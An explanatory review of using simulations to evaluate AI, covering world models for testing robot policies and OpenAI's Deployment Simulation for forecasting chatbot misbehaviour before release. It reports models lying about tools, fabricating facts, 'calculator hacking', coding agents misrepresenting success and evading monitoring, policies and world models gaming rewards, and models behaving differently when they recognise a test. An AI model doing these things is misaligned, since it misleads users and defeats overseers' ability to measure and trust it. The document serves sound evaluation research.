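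The second problem arises when developers train a policy inside the world model. Training reinforces whatever scores well there, including actions that score well only because the model is wrong. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting, but this did not work in the real game.

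In 2019, Michael Janner and colleagues reduced both problems by keeping rollouts short. Their method starts many simulated rollouts from states the agent has actually visited and stops each one after a few steps. A robot test can't easily do this, because a rollout usually has to reach the end of the task to show whether the policy succeeds. But short rollouts can help a robot choose its next move. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a world model called HF-WM to predict the next 16 steps for each of four candidate moves, starting from the actual scene each time. A separate model then picked the most promising move. Across 90 tasks in a conventional simulator, the success rate rose from 27.8% to 30.0%.

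Testing a finished policy in the world model is safer than training one there, because the policy hasn't been selected to suit the model's errors. Suppose 100 policies all succeed half the time on a real robot, and the world model's estimate for each is off by a random amount, typically 10 points. A policy chosen in advance gets the right score on average. But the highest of the 100 scores will be about 75%, and the extra 25 points are all error. Training tries far more than 100 variants and repeatedly adjusts the policy towards those that the model's errors favor.

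*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) trained robot policies by reinforcement learning inside two world models. One model had learned from human demonstrations and sometimes missed failures. Policies exploited these errors, and their success rates on a real robot fell. Training in the other model, which had learned from more varied data, raised real success rates by up to 65%. Training inside a world model can therefore work, but trials on the real robot were needed to show which model had helped.

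### Agreement with real success rates

Several studies from 2026 compare success rates in a world model with rates measured elsewhere. Yin and colleagues created 18 policies of widely varying skill and ran each one 20 times on the robot and 50 times in their model, PlayWorld. Jeon and colleagues generated 4,186 rollouts with eight policies and compared the scores with those on RoboArena, a public leaderboard of real-robot results. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, took their ground truth from a conventional simulator, which computes outcomes from programmed physics.

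| World model | Policies | Compared with | Actions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayWorld | 18 | real robot | chosen during the rollout | 0.88 |
| ProWorld | 3, on 4 tasks | real robot | chosen during the rollout | 0.95 |
| RoboWorld | 8 | real-robot leaderboard | chosen during the rollout | 0.99 |
| HF-WM | 6 | real robot | recorded earlier | 0.98 |
| DreamTrue | 4, on 3 tasks in 2 settings | conventional simulator | recorded earlier | 0.96 |

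These figures are impressive, but they can't be used to rank the world models. PlayWorld's correlation is the lowest partly because 20 real trials give only a rough estimate of a policy's success rate. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so even a perfect world model could not match the measured rates exactly.

In the last two tests, the researchers replayed actions that the policy had already taken in a real or conventionally simulated trial. These tests were not closed loops, because the policy never responded to a generated image. Such a test needs the actions from the original trial, so it can't replace that trial. Those actions may also reveal the result, for example if the robot reaches for the same object a second time. Reusing the actions may help explain why HF-WM's success rates were off by only 2.4 percentage points on average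 over 90 sessions per policy. If a policy succeeds half the time, two separate sets of 90 real trials would typically differ by about 6 points.

The choice of judge also affects the result. In a generated video, an object may vanish even if the policy made no error, and a yes-or-no verdict would count this as a failure. Jeon and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o score the robot's progress from 0 to 5. Switching to yes-or-no verdicts lowered the rank correlation with the leaderboard from 0.97 to 0.92.

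They also used image editing to move the starting scenes to eight extreme settings, including a spacecraft and a mine tunnel. The correlation with the same leaderboard was still 0.97. This is weak evidence that the test works in such places, because the leaderboard contains no trials in a spacecraft, and a world model whose predictions were unaffected by the new surroundings would correlate with it just as well.

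### Failed grasps shown as successes

World models often show a robot succeeding when it should have failed. For example, the gripper misses a cup, but the cup still rises with it in the generated video. Yin and colleagues call this "hallucinated success" and found that it was the most common error in the models they trained on data collected by people.

A learned simulation can overestimate how often a policy succeeds because most of its training videos show successful demonstrations. Suppose a gripper closes around a mug in 1,000 training videos and lifts it in 990. If the images don't show clearly whether the grip is firm, the best prediction from these data is a 99% chance that the mug will rise. A weak policy that really lifts the mug 40% of the time could then appear to succeed almost every time. Running more rollouts does not correct this error because they all share it.

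Li and colleagues counted such errors in 240 episodes, of which 144 had failed and 96 had succeeded in the conventional simulator. They compared their model with Ctrl-World, an earlier model from another team:

| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Failures shown as successes | 26 | 12 |
| Successes shown as failures | 13 | 11 |
| Error in the overall success rate | +5.4 points | +0.4 points |
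| Average error for one policy on one task in one setting | 12.9 points | 7.1 points |

DreamTrue's overall success rate is almost exactly right because its 12 false successes and 11 false failures nearly cancel. These errors cancel less well within a single combination of policy, task and setting, which had only ten episodes, so one wrong verdict changes its success rate by 10 points.

The obvious remedy is to train on more failures. Wang and colleagues took successful recordings in a physics simulator and replayed them with the arm slightly off target, so that it missed the object. The simulator's contact forces and gravity determined what happened next. Yin and colleagues let a robot play, with one model proposing tasks and a policy attempting them. The robot could run unattended for up to eight hours, including overnight, and missed grasps, slips and collisions occurred naturally. But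 variety alone was not enough, since a world model trained on recordings of people controlling the robot to play with the same objects gave the worst predictions of policy success, perhaps because people move the robot differently from a policy.

The other two teams used no videos of failures. They altered the actions in successful recordings, had the world model generate what would follow, and rewarded it for plausible results. The DreamTrue team had people mark defects in thousands of generated videos, such as an object rising without being gripped, and trained a reward model on their labels. On 160 altered action sequences, the share of videos with faulty interactions fell from 48% to 6%, as judged by people who did not know which model had made each video. Li and colleagues warn that if the camera's view is blocked, the reward can still favour a video that looks plausible but is physically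 wrong.

A world model trained on a reward can also learn to exploit it. When Tu and colleagues rewarded only physical plausibility, HF-WM tended to generate nearly still scenes, which contain few physical mistakes. Adding a second reward for following the robot's actions corrected this.

### High correlation with the wrong success rates

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and adding a constant to one set doesn't change it. Suppose three policies really succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time, and a world model estimates 40%, 60% and 80%. The correlation is 1, but every estimate is 20 points too high. The ranking is right, so a developer can still pick the best policy. But a developer who requires at least 75% success before using a policy would wrongly approve the third one.

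Wang and colleagues' results contain a real example. They tested their world model with and without the simulated failures and fitted a line to the 12 combinations of policy and task:

without failure data: predicted rate = 0.76 × real rate + 18.4

with failure data: predicted rate = 0.82 × real rate + 10.5

| Real success rate | Predicted without failure data | Predicted with failure data |
|---|---|---|
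| 0% | 18% | 11% |
| 20% | 34% | 27% |
| 50% | 56% | 52% |
| 80% | 79% | 76% |

The failure data removed nearly half of the inflation for the weakest policies, but the correlation rose only from 0.93 to 0.95, so the correlation alone doesn't show most of the improvement.

As with chatbots, a correction measured on one policy may not work for another. Without failure data, the model's estimated success rate is 18 points too high for a policy that always fails, but about right for one that succeeds 80% of the time. The developer therefore needs real trials of policies across the whole range of success rates.

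### How, where and when policies fail

A developer who wants to improve a policy also has to know why it fails. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether world models reproduce the reasons for failure. Its largest experiment ran five policies on 20 two-armed tasks in seven world models and in a conventional simulator, with 50 runs of each policy on each task. The researchers then repeated the simulator runs to show how closely even a perfect world model could be expected to match the first set.

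They divided failures into planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution failures, such as dropping the right one. They also recorded the stage of the task at which each run failed. The table gives the best result that any of the seven models achieved on each measure:

| | Best world model | Second run in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.60 | 0.94 |
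| Correlation of failure rates at each stage | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Average error in the rate of each type of failure | 15.9 points | 6.1 points |

DW05, the model with the best correlation for success rates, had a correlation of only 0.05 for the stages at which policies failed. So a model that compares policies' failure rates moderately well may still be nearly useless for comparing where they fail. In one task, a robot had to arrange blocks by size. In the simulator, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of runs and while placing it in 16%. In DreamDojo, a world model, these figures were 6% and 46%. A developer who trusted DreamDojo would have worked on how the robot places blocks, when the main problem was grasping them.

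The correlation of 0.60 for success rates is also far below the figures from the other studies. Part of the difference probably comes from the method. Zhang and colleagues compared policies within each task and then averaged over tasks, and three of their five policies were versions of the same one. The ProWorld and DreamTrue figures pool several tasks, so a world model's correlation rises if it correctly predicts lower success on hard tasks than on easy ones. The second run in the simulator reached 0.94 by the stricter within-task method, so random variation between runs can't explain the low score.

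Zhang and colleagues also examined when policies start to fail. They found 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes in which moving, turning or resizing an object had changed a policy's success rate by at least 30 percentage points in ten runs of each scene. They measured the rates again with new runs so that pairs selected by luck would not distort the comparison. The best world model for each kind of change identified the harder scene in 69% of pairs for position, 59% for orientation and 76% for size. The second measurement in the simulator agreed with the first in at least 95% of pairs.

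Across all seven models, 95% of the predictions underestimated the change in success rate, which makes a policy look more robust than it is. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate in the simulator from 100% to 0%. Two of the world models predicted a drop of 20 points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an improvement. A developer relying on any of the five that predicted no drop would have had no reason to test the policy at that angle.

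## Predicting a language model's misbehaviour before release

A chatbot's developer needs less of a generated world than a robot's, because people have already had real conversations with an earlier model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use such conversations to forecast how often a new OpenAI model will misbehave after release. Their method, called Deployment Simulation, has five steps:

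1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the earlier model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have another model grade every reply for each known kind. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

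Companies more often test models with prompts they wrote or selected to provoke bad behaviour. Such prompts can reveal severe failures, but not how often ordinary users will encounter them.

### What is real and what is generated

| | In the simulation | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Users' messages | real, written to the earlier model | real, written to the new model |
| Earlier replies in the conversation | from the earlier model | from the new model |
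| Reply to be graded | from the new model | from the new model |
| Surroundings, such as web search | a test set-up | the live product |
| Grades | from GPT-5 | from GPT-5 |

The new model generates only the reply, which is acceptable here because the forecast is about how the model behaves. The forecast can still be wrong if the conversations or the environment differ from those after release.

Comparing the forecast rate with the measured rate does not test whether the grades are correct. Suppose GPT-5, as the grader, misses half the lies about tools both before and after release. A forecast of 100 per 100,000 replies would match a measured rate of 100, even though the true rate is 200. False alarms also matter when the behaviour is rare. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 20,000 adds 5 per 100,000 to both rates, which is about as much as the whole measured rate for extremism.

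Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had already validated. Rechecking them would take a lot of human labelling. A few hundred labels can correct a grader of ordinary answers, but if a behaviour occurs in 10 of 100,000 replies, a random sample of 200 has only a 2% chance of containing even one case. For deception and similar behaviours, the graders also read the model's reasoning, which helps only if the reasoning shows what the model is doing.

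### Forecasts for three releases

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of forbidden content, such as hate, and most of the others were ways of misleading the user. They registered their first forecasts before the release in March 2026 and revised them in April, after improving the simulation but before looking at the real rates. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

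A developer may first want to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared the simulation's predictions with those from a set of difficult prompts, taken from past conversations in which models had misbehaved, for nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

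The simulation's lead over the difficult prompts is less certain than it looks. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where they drew almost no unsafe replies from any model and so could not predict the direction of change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in seven. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4, and the simulation was right in all four, the difficult prompts in two. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

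The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a real rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Across the three releases, forecasts and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some behaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others in every model, so almost any sensible forecast would correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

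The simulation was more accurate than those old rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the planned statistical test found no evidence of an advantage (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, this way of choosing categories favours the simulation. The error of a no-change forecast is the change itself, so it does worst in the categories with the largest changes. The simulation did better in only three of the other nine categories. Before release, a developer doesn't know which group a behaviour will fall into.

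Still, old rates can never warn of a change, and the simulation sometimes did. The table gives flagged replies per 100,000:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

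The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they became more common.

### A behaviour forecast 21 times too rarely

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser to do sums but behaves as though it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their automated search would have caught it before release. But for GPT-5.4, the real rate was 21 times the forecast, so a developer who trusted the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly gone when it was about to triple.

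To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply again in its own real conversations after release. The rate in this replay splits the error into two factors:

forecast/real rate = (forecast/replay rate) × (replay rate/real rate).

The replay uses the same model and surroundings as the forecast but different conversations. The real rate comes from the same kind of conversations as the replay, but in different surroundings. If the forecast is 10, the replay gives 20 and the real rate is 80, then different conversations account for a factor of 2 and different surroundings for a factor of 4. The two effects can also cancel, so a forecast may be accurate by luck.

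The largest errors came mainly from differences between the model's surroundings in the tests and in the live product. If the surroundings had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The calculator hacking forecast was off by a factor of 21, so the mismatch must account for a factor of at least 21/2.5, or about 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the live product's, which they say they have since fixed. That is plausible, but forecasts for later releases are needed to show whether the large errors have gone.

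A developer can look for a similar mismatch before release by replaying the earlier model in its own conversations, where the real rates are known. This should reveal a software fault that affects both models, but it could miss one that matters only for something the new model does.

Changes in how people use a chatbot are harder to fix. In a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to the instructions that OpenAI gives its models may explain part of the variation during deployment. Williams and colleagues now think it might have been better to use only the most recent conversations.

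Simulations are unlikely to reveal very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. In these experiments, OpenAI did not expect to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

To test GPT-5.5 before release, researchers had it redo the last part of about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used agents based on GPT-5.4. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a session, and their results depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.4 write what each tool would have returned.

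The tool simulator had four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical call could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a searchable database of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services.

The copy of the code matters because a command that runs in it returns a real result, which the simulator doesn't have to invent.

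A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, then saw two continuations of the same session, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This shows that the judge could hardly tell the two apart, but another judge might be able to. The judge and the simulator were the same model, so they may make the same mistakes about what a tool's output looks like. The researchers had also spent eight rounds adjusting the simulator's instructions to fool the judge, though they improved the judge's instructions as well.

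Even a perfect judge could give this score to a simulation that misses what matters. Suppose 1% of real sessions contain a service failure that leads the agent to misbehave, and the simulator never produces one. The judge recognises the real session in that 1% of pairs and has to guess in the rest, so it picks the simulated session in

0.99 × 50% = 49.5%

of pairs. That equals the score in the experiment, yet the simulation would have missed every case of this misbehaviour. The example is realistic, because Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. Giving the simulator the original session helps it reproduce them.

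Comparing misbehaviour rates is a better test. When GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions with simulated tools, its rates were close to the real ones, though OpenAI describes them as only just within the margin of error. This is encouraging, but the original session is most useful when a model repeats what it did before, so it helps less with a new model that takes a different route.

Some independent evidence supports building on real sessions. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut public coding sessions partway through and had one model play both the user and the tools while another acted as the agent. A judge compared each continued session with a different real session and found the continued one more realistic 42% of the time. The original sessions scored 43% in the same test, and scenarios written from scratch scored 29%. This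 test was easier than OpenAI's because part of each continued session was real. The model playing the user also steered the agent towards a particular temptation, such as a colleague's password in a nearby file, so the results don't predict how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

### Older public conversations

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's private conversations. To test how well the forecasts work without them, Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the publication of their chats. Three GPT-5 models each wrote a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time,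 versus 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that these old chats even drew calculator hacking from GPT-5.1, at about the rate seen after release. But the forecasts were much worse for six behaviours linked to agents' work, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll put the errors there at about 37 times those in the other categories. That figure can't be on the same scale as their average error of 3.6 for all misalignment categories, because these six make up most of them, so it is safer not to rely on it. WildChat is a poor source for such tasks, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

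Researchers could use newer public data in place of WildChat. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions, some of them public. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. Even with such data, a developer would still have to compare the forecasts with private data.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. Each model replied to 10,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply was misaligned. They acknowledge that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, may favour other OpenAI models. When they repeated the comparison with OpenAI's o3 as judge, only 5 of 105 pairs of models changed order. This does little to rule out favouritism, because both judges come from OpenAI and could share the same bias.

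A comparison with Petri, an auditing tool from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, is more reassuring. Petri uses invented scenarios instead of real chats, but it ordered 53 of 55 pairs of models the same way as the OpenAI judge. If the judge had strongly favoured OpenAI's models, the two rankings would probably have differed more. As in the robot tests, the rates themselves could still be wrong.

### How often models recognise a test

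A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition by showing complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for any thoughts about oversight, such as what a grader might want.

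| Source of the transcript | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The format of the usual tests often revealed that they were tests, for example when a prompt looked like an exam question. Many of the false alarms in real conversations seem to have come from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

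These results strongly support starting from real conversations, but GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In an actual forecast, the earlier replies come from a different model, and the new model might detect that they don't sound like its own. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models tell tests from real use, avoids a similar problem by collecting fresh test transcripts from every model it examines, so that they reflect that model's own behaviour.

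The simulation also produced slightly less suspicion than real use on all three measures. A comment on the LessWrong version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests this is because tool errors and other surprises make a model suspect it is being tested. If the simulation had too few of these surprises, it would also miss any misbehaviour they cause.

Models do not always behave better when they recognise a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that six models did worse in safety tests for agents than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

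Newer models may react more strongly to the mention of a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one artificial task, but it is a reason to repeat OpenAI's measurements on newer models.

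### Checks since June 2026

No outside group seems to have replicated the forecasts by early December 2026. A full replication would require a developer's private conversations, the unreleased model and the real misbehaviour rates after release. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a more limited check, agreed in November, in which Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing its internal alignment evaluations. OpenAI still uses Deployment Simulation, which its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

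Misbehaviour on new kinds of work may be the hardest to forecast from old conversations. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when employees began using a model trained for long tasks, it failed in new ways that the company's pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and monitoring. Replaying an earlier model's sessions would probably miss such failures if that model had never worked on a task for long enough to encounter them.
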